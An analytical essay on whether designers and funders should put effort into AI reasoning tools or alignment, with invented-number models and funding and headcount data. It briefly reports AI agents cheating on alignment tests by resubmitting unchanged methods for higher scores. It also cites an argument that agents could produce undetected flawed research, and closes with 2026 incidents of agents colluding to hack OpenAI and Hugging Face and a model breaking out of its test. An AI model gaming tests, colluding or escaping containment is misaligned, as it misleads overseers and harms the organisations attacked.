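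However, much alignment work lacks public tests like those available for all ten faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that agents could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident that a dangerous model is safe. They argue that this could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage anything. Where agents did have tests, some cheated. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts among 1,601, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

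For the designer's choice, it doesn't matter how much AI changes tools or alignment in isolation. Her switching point is

value ratio at which she should switch = her net contribution to tools ÷ her net contribution to alignment.

If AI makes her 50% more productive at both, her tool work rises from 10 units to 15 and her alignment work from 2 to 3, so the switching point stays at 5. If it triples her alignment work to 6 units while her tool work rises to 15, the switching point falls to 2.5. But if agents would have done nearly all of that alignment work without her, she adds almost nothing there, and she should build tools even if she contributes only 3 units. She therefore needs to know how AI changes what she adds to alignment as well as how much easier it makes software to build.

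The value ratio may also change. Once agents can fix well-measured faults cheaply, another person who fixes them adds little. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones. Most of that work requires research knowledge, so the designer's friend in machine learning probably keeps his advantage in alignment. The designer may keep a smaller one in tools, where somebody has to understand the users.

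Her skill might become more useful to alignment in one area, helping people review the work of AI agents. The agents produced far more methods than people could rerun, so each had to write a short paper on its method before training. Somebody still has to read those papers and decide which to trust, and the software company had the same problem with its pull requests. A designer who can help tired experts spot a bad method or pull request in a long list may find work in either field.

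### Build now or wait

If tools will soon be cheap to make, she could do something else until then. Forethought's main reason for not waiting is that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted. An early, mediocre tool may therefore keep its users after better ones appear, especially if its answers praise it and disparage its rivals.

The designer's own tool could be the mediocre one. Forethought answers that some tool will come first anyway, and that it would be bad if the people who worry about misplaced trust were the ones who held back. That argument is persuasive when a rival is about to launch. If nobody else is close, people could end up trusting a poor early tool when they would otherwise have waited for a better one.

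The case for waiting is that much of this year's work will lose its value. An AI system may soon write in a day what takes the designer a month. Better models also remove the need to work around the weaknesses of current ones, as Ought had to do to get Elicit to summarise several papers. Finnveden's doubts about short-run improvements in AI reasoning apply here too.

In a rough example, again with invented numbers, the designer can build a tool in twelve months, and people's use of it is worth 1 unit a month. A company will release its own version in month fifteen. Her best alternative is alignment work that produces 2 units a year, or 6 at a value ratio of 3. Building the tool would gain 3 units in the three months before the company's release but give up 6 units of alignment work, so she should leave it to the company.

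Now suppose that her version is better by a quarter of a unit a month, and that launching first might let her keep the users for three more years. That would be worth 9 units if it were certain, so she needs a better than one in three chance of it to make building worthwhile. If no company were planning a version, she could build the tool now, or wait two years and build it in two months. Waiting would save ten months of her time, worth 5 units, but people would get the tool fourteen months later and lose 14 units of benefit.

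Nobody has measured how long early trust in a reasoning tool lasts, so the one in three is a guess. The app stores give some reason to hurry, because a tool released later will have many more competitors. But most new apps there get almost no users, and releasing a tool early can't win lasting trust if nobody uses it.

A builder can also divide the work, doing now the parts that will take just as long later and leaving the rest. For a forecasting tool, Forethought thinks the best early investment may be data, such as models trained only on text from before a certain date, which developers can test on questions whose answers the models haven't seen. It sees more reason to hurry with a misinformation tracker, because such tools currently need editorial judgement, which responsible groups tend to have more of. Automation would make computing power matter more, and irresponsible groups can buy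 that just as easily. Forethought also worries that people might adopt tools for clarifying difficult concepts before anyone can tell whether the tools help, so a designer who is good at winning users could do harm.

Forethought also suggests that well-meaning groups with little money could publicly test other people's tools instead of building their own, which would be cheaper and might push richer developers to do better. The designer could make the results easy for the public to read, but such a group would probably hire test writers first.

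## Which funders have an edge in reasoning tools

Someone would have to pay those test writers. The designer's time comes with particular skills, but money doesn't, so a funder has an edge in reasoning tools only if something besides its money sets it apart.

A funder may have an edge in reasoning tools because it is unusually good at judging software projects, knows officials or editors who would try a new tool, or can tolerate failures that other funders couldn't justify to their boards. Its mandate may also stop it from funding alignment, or its capital may have to earn a return, which rules out research that nobody will buy.

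Donors from the software industry would most naturally claim judgement as their edge. It looks like the funder's version of a builder's skill, but a funder can borrow judgement from a specialist, whereas a designer can't borrow a researcher's training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposed tool in five produces 10 units of work for each $100,000 and the rest produce nothing. A donor who picked at random would get 2 units on average, and one who knows software well enough to be right half the time would get 5. If she picked alignment projects herself, she might get 1 unit of alignment work for the same money, so she should fund tools unless a unit of alignment work is worth more than 5 units of tool work. But she could give the money to a specialist who gets 2 units, and then she should fund alignment if a unit of it is worth more than 2.5 units of tool work.

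### How other funders react

Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round, delegated in this way to twelve outside evaluators in 2025. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each evaluator estimated how much good further money would do at each applicant, Tallinn set how far to defer to each evaluator, and software simulated many ways of dividing the budget. He could then make final adjustments. The round led to $34.33 million in recommended grants.

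If a donor has already funded a forecasting platform, a grant evaluator will probably consider another dollar for it less useful and favour another applicant. This makes money fungible, meaning that a gift to one cause frees other funders' money for another.

For example, suppose a donor gives $1 million to reasoning tools, and other funders respond by moving $0.6 million of theirs from tools to alignment. Tools end up with only $0.4 million more, and alignment gains $0.6 million. In general,

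value of a gift = (1 − f) × value of the money in the chosen cause + f × value of the money where other funders move it,

where f is the share that the others move, here 0.6. If a dollar does three times as much good in alignment as in tools, her gift is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 3, or as much as $2.2 million spent on tools. If the other funders move their money to something she considers useless, it is worth only $0.4 million.

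The formula can lead to odd conclusions. If she had given the $1 million to alignment instead, and other funders had moved $0.6 million from alignment to tools, her gift would have been worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6, or $1.8 million. She would have helped alignment more by giving to tools. The two reactions are unlikely to be equally strong, though, because funders can withdraw only what they would otherwise have spent. A gift to a tool that nobody else was going to support therefore frees no money for alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in 2025, so even a large gift to Metaculus before the round could have freed no more than $750,000 of that fund's money.

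The fund made about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as pledges to match outside donations up to a limit. A donor who triggers a match brings in Tallinn's money as well as her own, but he might well have given it to another organisation she values otherwise. Applicants chose whether to take their funding in this form. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, received a pledge of $428,000, while neither Metaculus nor Sage Future, which develops forecasting tools, received one. Donors would therefore have found a match more easily in alignment.

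### Foundations with a mandate for truth or democracy

A foundation set up to defend free expression may not be allowed to fund research into how AI models work internally. If it funds a reasoning tool, the money comes from other free-expression work, not from alignment. This is the closest funders come to comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense. An unrestricted donor who would otherwise have funded the tool can then spend her money on alignment.

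The clearest example is a $1 million programme for open-source projects that help AI advance the search for truth. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) launched it in May 2025 with the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds AI prototypes (FIRE, 2025). The programme chose its first 27 builders from hundreds of applications (Cosmos Institute, *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*). A second group of 24 received grants of $1,000 to $10,000 each, or at most $240,000 in total (Cosmos Institute, *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*).

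*Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* describes a later round, the Cosmos Institute's largest. FIRE partnered on 33 of the 80 projects. They include a browser extension that shows sources and competing evidence, an assistant for legislators that cites public records, and a tool that maps whether a claim is corroborated, contested or based on a single source. The institute says it backs work that moves too quickly for traditional research funders and may not interest AI companies or fit the main approaches in AI safety.

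In reasoning tools, a funder's edge comes as much from tolerating risk as from its mandate. Cosmos Institute asks for no credentials and expects a major result within 90 days (*Cosmos Grants Are Back*). If a $5,000 project fails, the funder loses little and may learn something about the builder. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists a similar $5,000 grant for prediction-market interfaces that ordinary people could use, the sort of project a designer could get funded.

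Grants this small can't pay for much work. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* advertised $250,000 to $350,000 a year for one engineer to maintain its grant software. At those rates, $10,000 pays for about two weeks of an engineer's time. It might cover a prototype, but not a trial of whether people who use the tool are right more often.

Larger foundations could pay for such trials. Granted AI's *Humanity AI 500 million coalition* (2026) describes a group of foundations that has pledged $500 million and made its first $18 million of grants to nine organisations. It is also spending $3 million on an initiative called AI Civics. None of the nine does technical safety research, so if foundations like these paid for a voters' fact-checker, they would take almost nothing from alignment. However, the account comes from a company's blog, and the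 programme is about holding AI to account rather than building tools.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a rough test of how a mandate affects funding recommendations. Besides its six main evaluators, it appointed three to look for projects that protect freedom and three to look for projects that promote fairness. The two smaller panels recommended a total of $614,000 for Sage Future, the Plurality Institute, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Meaning Alignment Institute, none of which received a recommendation from the main panel. But the smaller panels freely recommended projects outside their mandates, and the freedom panel's largest recommendation, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. With so few people on each panel, personal taste may explain the pattern as well as the mandates do.

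A funder's mandate also affects which tools get built. FIRE said it wanted projects that build freedom into AI "rather than censorship or control". An extension that shows both sides of a dispute fits that aim easily, but a tracker that labels posts false might not, even if readers would benefit more from the label.

### Funders who specialise in AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and similar funders can pay for either tools or alignment, so the objection that tools take scarce resources from more urgent work applies most directly to them. Their advantage is that they have thought about which decisions matter most to AI risk. Elicit's drift towards the life sciences suggests that someone has to keep checking who a tool is for, and a safety funder is well placed to make such checks a condition of its support.

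These funders have spent little on reasoning tools. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 total as AI work and puts forecasting in the small remainder. Metaculus and Sage Future together received $920,000, or 2.7% of the total. The share rises to 4.3% if Forethought and the three other organisations that got money only from the smaller panels are included, though their work is at most partly about such tools. MATS, the largest training programme described earlier, received $289,000, about a third as much as the two forecasting organisations. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and planned to announce its recommendations through the autumn.

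In its *Request for Proposals* for forecasting and reasoning projects, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) planned $8 million to $10 million in grants for applications received by 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

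Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. A general shortage of money seems unlikely, since its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and that it aimed to grow significantly again in 2026. The closure also probably doesn't reflect a judgment against reasoning tools as a whole. Another Coefficient Giving programme, which funds courses, fellowships and conferences, lists AI for epistemics as an eligible subject, according to CSDE's *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, an undated notice from a University of Washington research centre.

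A forecaster who once ranked first on the site Manifold argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good with their money, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with little to show for it. He can point to hens out of cages and families out of poverty as results of other giving, but not to a decision that was demonstrably better because of a forecast. He suspects that forecasting became part of the movement's culture because its members enjoy it, which is the same charge made against the designer. He also says that funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes have to stop when those successes don't come.

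His total is a rough sum from a funder's spreadsheets, and he accepted a correction from one organisation that said it had never received the millions he credited to it. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on such grants, replied that much of its influence on AI companies and government agencies is confidential. The chief executive named one public case, in which the institute's forecasts helped to prompt a call for better AI tests from Coefficient Giving, a funder that already supported the field. The reply may be accurate, but outsiders can't check most of it.

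One commenter, who works at Founders Pledge, sees little point in paying for slightly more accurate probabilities, because he knows of no important institution that would act differently on 65% than on 63%. His organisation paid to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, where the people he interviewed cared less about the forecasts than about the habits needed to make them, such as stating questions precisely and airing disagreements. Another commenter thinks donors could help where an official body would use forecasts but has no authority to pay for them. In both cases the funder's advantage is access to an institution that will use the tool, which donors without that access would find hard to copy.

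The closure has probably made forecasting money more fungible. A dedicated forecasting fund has some reason to spend its budget on forecasting whatever outside donors do. Forecasting grants now come from Coefficient Giving's AI fund, where they compete with other AI work, so an outside donor's gift to a forecasting tool is more likely to free money for alignment.

The research philanthropy Schmidt Sciences has also supported AI safety directly. It contributed to a joint fund of over $10 million, set up in late 2023 for safety research and independent evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The table compares the sums these funders have announced.

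| Funder | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation, 2025 | $25,000–$50,000 for each fellow | Twelve weeks planning and prototyping reasoning tools |
| FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, from May 2025 | $1 million | Open-source AI projects for truth-seeking |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $920,000 of $34.33 million | General support for Metaculus and Sage Future |
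| Coefficient Giving, early 2026 | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI companies and others, from late 2023 | Over $10 million in total | AI safety research and evaluations, not reasoning tools |

### Investors and people who know software

Some people who have built successful software can tell whether a team will finish a product and whether anyone will want it. Coefficient Giving evidently valued that ability in applicants, since it counted a record of winning many users as relevant experience. But if a specialist funder can get the same judgement by hiring a former product manager for a week, the entrepreneur's only remaining advantage is her willingness to act on it. Her advantage is larger if she also advises the team or finds its first customers.

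Investors have a stronger claim to an edge in reasoning tools, mainly because their money could not have been given as grants. A venture fund that has promised its backers a return can't give $1 million to a laboratory that will never sell anything. If it invests in a fact-checker, that money would otherwise have gone to another start-up rather than to an alignment project.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, describes his Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies working on problems such as fact verification, cybersecurity and insurance for AI agents. He argues that safety won't grow large enough on philanthropy and regulation alone, and compares it to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that he thinks makes online business possible. Although he has a fund to promote, he also lists dangers that profit alone is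 unlikely to solve. One is the social fragmentation that follows when people can't agree on what is real, which makers of public fact-checkers are trying to prevent.

The claim that investor money takes nothing from alignment funding needs checking in each case, because people who back a safety-minded fund might otherwise have donated. If a quarter of a $1 million investment would have gone to alignment, the investment costs alignment $250,000, even though the full $1 million is invested for a return.

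The case against investor funding is that the need for revenue shapes the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 government teams would each pay $5,000 a year for a tool that helps them judge evidence about AI, bringing in $1 million a year. A donor might be delighted with that, but investors who had valued the company at $100 million, as Elicit's did, would press it to find richer customers.

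Prediction markets are a better documented case. Investors have put billions of dollars into Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on future events, but according to the former Manifold champion, much of the betting is on basketball players and on whether Bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive adds that the markets offer no good way to forecast what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, which is often what decision makers most want to know.

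Forethought therefore advises people to support development in organisations whose incentives match the public good, rather than ones that depend on engagement, profit or political influence. It argues that incentives affect thousands of small decisions about design, access and price, as well as what the makers try to improve. A board can forbid an obvious abuse, but it won't notice every time a team chooses the more flattering wording. Forethought admits that few organisations have both good incentives and plenty of money.

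Grants can also distort a product, because a team that lives on them has to impress a few grant makers and may build whatever looks good in a presentation. It can also lose its income suddenly, as applicants to the Forecasting Fund found. A company with paying customers is less exposed to that risk. It might make sense to invest in tools whose buyers can judge their accuracy, as a drug company probably can, and to give grants for tools whose buyers can't, or where the people who most need them won't pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides case by case whether to give a company a grant or take a stake in it. Coefficient Giving also accepted companies but held them to a higher standard than non-profits.

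### AI companies and their computing power

Forethought expects the best tools will eventually need large computing budgets, so it wants AI companies, major philanthropists and governments to take an interest now. An AI company can supply computing power for less than a charity would pay, and it can give outsiders access to models before release. Some companies already make smaller gifts of this kind. Prime Intellect, for example, supplies computing power to Cosmos grantees.

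Compute donated to reasoning tools can displace alignment work about as easily as cash can, unless the machines would otherwise be idle, because Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also use compute.

AI companies also have mixed motives. Coefficient Giving expected them to reduce glaring mistakes, such as invented court cases, on their own because customers complain about them. It thought many subtler errors and biases would remain because they wouldn't hurt sales. Companies are well placed to correct these but have little commercial reason to look for them. Philanthropists could pay for public comparisons of how well models reason, which Coefficient Giving and Forethought both hoped would push developers to improve.

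Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the joint safety fund that Schmidt Sciences supported. The fund paid for safety research and evaluations. This shows that companies will help fund outside scrutiny, but not that they will help fund reasoning tools.

### What the fellowship cost

The Future of Life Foundation funded people instead of finished projects. If its 2025 fellowship had 30 fellows, as secondary accounts report, the stipends came to between $0.75 million and $1.5 million, before the cost of the office and other support. Each stipend was equivalent to roughly $108,000 to $217,000 a year.

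Training in alignment can cost less per year. The similarly named Future of Life Institute funds doctoral students who work on preventing AI from causing human extinction. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, each student gets tuition and fees for five years, plus a stipend of up to $40,000 and $10,000 for research expenses each year. That is up to $250,000 per student before tuition and fees. At that rate, the stipends from the fellowship described above would have paid for three to six such students.

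However, a doctorate takes five years and the fellowship took twelve weeks, so cost per person matters less than cost per person who goes on to do useful work. If three of the 30 fellows started projects that lasted, which is a guess, the stipends cost $250,000 to $500,000 per successful fellow. If three of every five doctoral students stayed in alignment, also a guess, each one who stayed would have cost about $417,000, plus tuition and fees. On those guesses, the two programmes cost about the same. If ten fellows started lasting projects, the fellowship would be far cheaper.

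A comparison with MATS would be more informative, because its fellowships are also short. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to MATS doesn't show the cost per fellow, because it was one of several contributions to a programme with more than a hundred fellows in a cohort.

### If people are scarcer than money

AI safety employers said in early 2026 that they lacked people more than money. If that is also true of reasoning tools, a new grant may mostly help one employer outbid another. At the salaries the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software arm offered, $1 million pays three or four engineers for a year. Hiring them adds to the field if they come from unrelated work, such as hotel booking software, but if they leave a safeguards team to build a fact-checker, the donor has unintentionally moved work from alignment to tools.

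Grants can also raise the salaries of people already in the field. Suppose eight people have the right skills and earn $200,000 each, or $1.6 million in total. A donor adds $1 million, expecting to hire five more. But newcomers won't come for less than $260,000, and employers have to pay their existing staff the same or lose them. The $2.6 million now pays for ten people. The donor has added two, at $500,000 each, because $480,000 of her money went to raises for the original eight.

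Limits on what extra money can buy affect alignment at least as much as reasoning tools, which gives funders, but not builders, a reason to favor tools. A unit of alignment work may be worth six units of tool work, but if laboratories lack supervisors, another $250,000 might buy only half a unit of alignment work, worth three units of tool work. If the same money would hire an industry designer who did four units of work on a tool, the donor should fund the tool because her money would accomplish more there, even though she would tell a talented researcher to choose alignment.

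Donors can pay for computing power, records of forecasts or an ordinary design firm without drawing on the small group of people who understand AI risk. They can also pay outsiders to try the work, as the Future of Life Foundation did. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, argues for acting soon even if much more money is on its way, because large grants go to established organisations, which needed small grants to get started and then time to grow. By this reasoning, giving an unknown builder $10,000 early may do more than five employers later spending $1 million competing to hire her.

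Before they commit money, funders can find out whether a project would draw people away from alignment work. Applicants can usually say whom they hope to hire, where those people work now, and what would persuade them to leave. If most of them work on alignment teams, the funder should weigh the loss to alignment against the gain to reasoning tools.

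## How many people can move

A funder can ask applicants where their recruits would come from, and so learn whether a project would draw people away from alignment. This won't tell the funder how large the whole field should be, but two organisations have published answers to that question.

Forethought wrote in March 2025 that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on helpful AI applications, and thought that more than half might reasonably do so once the applications were in wide use. 80,000 Hours suggested in September 2025 that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work on AI tools for decision making. It ranked the area below its top priorities, and still did a year later. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists the tools under emerging priorities and loss of control over AI among the core problems.

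### From a percentage to a headcount

Nearly a third of the AI safety field is only a few hundred people. The latest detailed count, from September 2025, is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Thirty percent of that total of 1,100 is 330.

The count is probably too low. Its author searched for organisations with an AI research assistant, then estimated each one's staff from its website. This method misses academics who do the same work without calling it AI safety, as one of them pointed out in a comment. Of 954 AI safety papers accepted by two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The list also includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at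 Anthropic. Some errors raise the count. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and then 40. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but someone there guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant.

Other estimates vary widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a rough figure based on how AI companies are staffed. 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. Todd is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment alone, though he says the estimates 80,000 Hours commissioned haven't been published.

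| Assumed size of the field | Where the figure comes from | 30% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | The September 2025 count | 330 |
| 1,330 | The same count after a year's growth at 21%, the rate for technical staff | 400 |
| 3,000 | One reading of "a few thousand" | 900 |

So the two answers could be almost the same or differ about threefold, depending on who counts as part of the field.

They also cover different work. Forethought's 30% includes people who make fact-checking tools and negotiation software, as well as people who automate alignment research, improve information security or build systems to detect dangerous pathogens. 80,000 Hours includes the first group but treats the rest as part of other problems. Forethought doesn't say how it would divide its 30%. If it split 330 people evenly among tools for understanding, tools for coordination and tools aimed at particular risks, only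 110 would work on tools for understanding. Forethought may therefore want no more people building fact-checking tools than 80,000 Hours does.

The more important difference is where the people would come from. Forethought asks people who already work on existential risk to change what they do. 80,000 Hours addresses anyone with the right traits, and says projects also need product managers and operations staff who aren't technical experts. A designer from a travel site would add to 80,000 Hours' few hundred without taking anyone away from alignment.

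80,000 Hours isn't sure of its number. Its article mentions a few hundred people in one place and a few hundred more in another, and Zershaaneh, who announced the article on a forum, wrote of "hundreds more people". The difference hardly matters because only a handful of projects are under way. The article also notes that Forethought is more optimistic and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the field.

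One reader of Forethought's essay agreed with much of it but put the right share nearer 5%, or about 55 people on the 2025 count. He argued that politicians and businesses would pay for better predictions and negotiation software, so the community should concentrate on automating its own safety research. A co-author of the essay replied that whoever is winning the AI race will also want safety research automated. The argument that somebody will build it anyway therefore applies to both kinds of work, and the choice between them depends on which is more valuable to have a little earlier.

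### Forethought's two reasons

Forethought thinks applications offer more leverage than direct technical work because they can steer much more AI labour. This argument is most convincing for automated alignment research, where agents can already try many fixes for a single fault. A fact-checker may also use a great deal of AI labour, but its results have no effect until people read and believe them. Applications have also lost some of their advantage since 2025, because alignment researchers now direct agents themselves and get much of the same leverage without changing fields.

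Forethought adds that few people have explored the area. That is a good reason for the first few dozen people to enter it, but the reason could soon disappear, as forecasting shows. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Most of these systems come from specialist start-ups, but Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. A builder who improves ordinary forecasts may therefore be bringing those improvements only six months sooner. At the designer's invented rate of 10 units a year, that is worth 5 units, half as much as a tool nobody else would build. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are less settled and probably offer more of the remaining opportunity.

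Forethought's second reason is that many people can build applications in parallel, while people in politics compete for a few levers. A team can start a new tool without permission, but a campaign to delay a dangerous technology needs officials or companies to agree. Teams that build in parallel may still compete for the same users, though. Ten teams making briefing tools for the officials who handle AI would be competing for the attention of the same few hundred people. Something similar has already happened in app stores, where the number of new apps has about doubled but the total number of ratings has not grown.

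There may also be more ways to act through politics than there were in March 2025. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, mentions several proposals in Congress to slow the most advanced AI and a Californian law requiring the largest companies to report how they manage risks. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised seven projects against AI risk that "millions can help with". If that is even partly right, political work has room for many more people, though few of them would get jobs writing laws, which are still scarce and in many cases require living in the right capital.

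### When the next recruit adds less

Neither reason shows that the three-hundredth recruit would contribute as much as the third. The first people to enter a field can take the best ideas, and later ones have to choose from what is left or compete with the early teams.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first recruit to reasoning tools adds 10 units a year and that each further hundred recruits lower the next person's contribution by 2. If every recruit could otherwise do alignment work worth 6 units a year, recruitment should stop at 200 people, because the next person would also add 6. If the recruits come from hotel booking and would otherwise do nothing about AI, recruitment can continue to 500, where the next person would add nothing.

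It is easy to move too many people, because people tend to look at averages. At 350 recruits the average contribution is 6.5 units, more than the 6 available in alignment, but the last recruit adds only 3. Moving the first 200 people gains 400 units in total, and moving another 150 loses 225 of them.

Returns diminish in alignment as well. If 600 people already do technical safety work and only a few dozen build reasoning tools, the next researcher may add less to alignment than the value ratio suggests, because that ratio was meant to describe the next unit of work, not the typical one. This is the strongest case for moving some people to tools. It weakens as they move, because each move takes a person from alignment and adds one to tools.

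The returns to adding people might also rise at first. 80,000 Hours says that a project can attract investment and build knowledge that speeds up later ones, even if a rival overtakes it. It hopes that a few hundred people would "pave the way" for others if the field proves promising. On that view, the first few hundred are partly an experiment, and nobody has to decide yet whether half the existential-risk field should follow.

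Even a few hundred people would be hard to employ. In teams of five, 300 people would need 60 projects. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person per year, they would need $60 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a little over half that for all its causes in 2025, and investors have put about half that into Elicit since it was founded. Commercial customers could cover some of the cost, but they would then choose which tools get made.

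### What 59 people at a summit thought

A February 2026 survey gives some evidence of what leaders in the field want more of. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on existential risk, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

In answer to one question, 58 people chose up to three of fourteen areas as most needing significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, which is somewhat below the roughly 21% each area would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

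This counts against the claim that there is too little useful political work for more people to do, since many attendees knew that work well and wanted more of it. It also makes a value ratio of 6 for technical alignment look high, though the ratio for policy might be even higher. But the question was about additional resources, so someone could think technical research matters most and still believe it already gets a fair share.

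The discussion published with the results doesn't mention reasoning tools, so the survey can't show whether attendees ranked them low or weren't able to choose them. It shouldn't count as evidence for or against the 30%.

A more general weakness is that the 59 people in the sample knew the same arguments, so their answers weren't independent judgments. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen people partly for belonging to a single cluster of opinion, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks. Widely read memos had also urged attendees to prioritise the danger of people using AI to seize power, the category that gained most support in another question. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one outlook, but replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading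 them. That reduces the worry about the memos but not about the shared outlook.

On average, the respondents wanted slightly fewer resources to go towards preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AI to be able to do almost all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected this later leaned towards fewer.

### The cost of drawing on alignment

How much harm a recruiting drive could do depends on its displacement, the share of recruits to reasoning tools who would otherwise have done alignment or policy work. Using the designer's figures, a recruit who builds a tool three months before a company would have released it adds 2.5 units. An alignment post that then stays empty costs 12, at a value ratio of 6. If *d* is the displacement, the average recruit changes the total by

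2.5 − 12*d*.

The net gain is zero when *d* is 2.5 ÷ 12, or about 21%, and above that the move does more harm than good. If 330 people moved, they would add 825 units to reasoning tools, but 69 empty alignment posts would cancel that gain.

The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions, as the table shows. Every figure in it is invented.

| Gain from each recruit to tools | Loss for each displaced recruit | Displacement at which the move starts to do harm |
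|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12: the post stays empty, value ratio 6 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 6: the post stays empty, value ratio 3 | 42% |
| 10: nobody else would build the tool | 12: the post stays empty, value ratio 6 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 1.2: another candidate takes the post, value ratio 6 | Never |
| 2.5 | 72: a researcher who would do 12 units, post stays empty | About 3.5% |

Under Forethought's proposal, nearly everyone who moved would come from existing work on existential risk, so displacement would be close to 100% for those who had been in alignment or policy. That would do harm in every row but the fourth. Forethought would probably reject such a high value ratio, and at a ratio below 1.25 even complete displacement does no harm when the people moving are like the designer. The calculation can't settle which ratio is right, but it does show that people who accept a high one should want recruits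 from outside the field.

The last two rows matter because some displaced people are harder to replace than others. Junior posts are probably easy to refill, since the best-known fellowship turns away most applicants. A field-builder who reviewed the hiring evidence in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships that year, which is more people than the September 2025 count found in the whole field. Employers lack experienced people to supervise them. A reasoning-tool project that hires a recent fellow may therefore set alignment back very little, while one that hires a senior researcher as chief scientist could cancel out the good done by dozens of designers.

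Nobody appears to have published data on what people did before they started working on AI reasoning tools. The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship was open to people from almost any career, so anywhere from none to nearly all of its fellows might otherwise have worked on alignment or policy. Ought's founders came from alignment research, but founders' backgrounds are a poor guide to those of the engineers they hire.

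Even a list of previous employers could mislead. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, at a third of the pay. If a fact-checking start-up had hired him instead, the Amazon offer might have made him look like a recruit from industry, when in fact AI safety would have lost him. To measure displacement properly, a fellowship could check what its narrowly rejected applicants are doing a year later, since this is the best available guide to what the successful ones gave up.

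### After the summer of 2026

Both published numbers predate the events that changed the public argument about AI. As Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts, OpenAI disclosed that large groups of its agents had worked together to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These incidents were similar to the break-ins by Anthropic's models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

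Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, draws the strongest conclusion. She used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should switch to AI safety, because many were already doing important work. By the end of November 2026 she was saying that everyone who could help should spend 2027 on it. She thinks AI research may soon speed up so much that within 12 to 18 months companies could have models that nobody can control or switch off. Her forecast rests partly on other people's changing views, and she says there may be more time. In October 80,000 Hours had told staff at AI companies to ask whether their project was still their best chance to delay self-improving AI or stop it going badly, and to move at once if it wasn't.

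The July incidents make alignment and security look more valuable because they showed that a model can break out of its test, which someone could previously have called a thought experiment. Employers are also hiring more. LinkedIn found that demand for AI safety jobs rose 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category ranges from technical research to putting safeguards into products, so some of the new jobs may suit builders.

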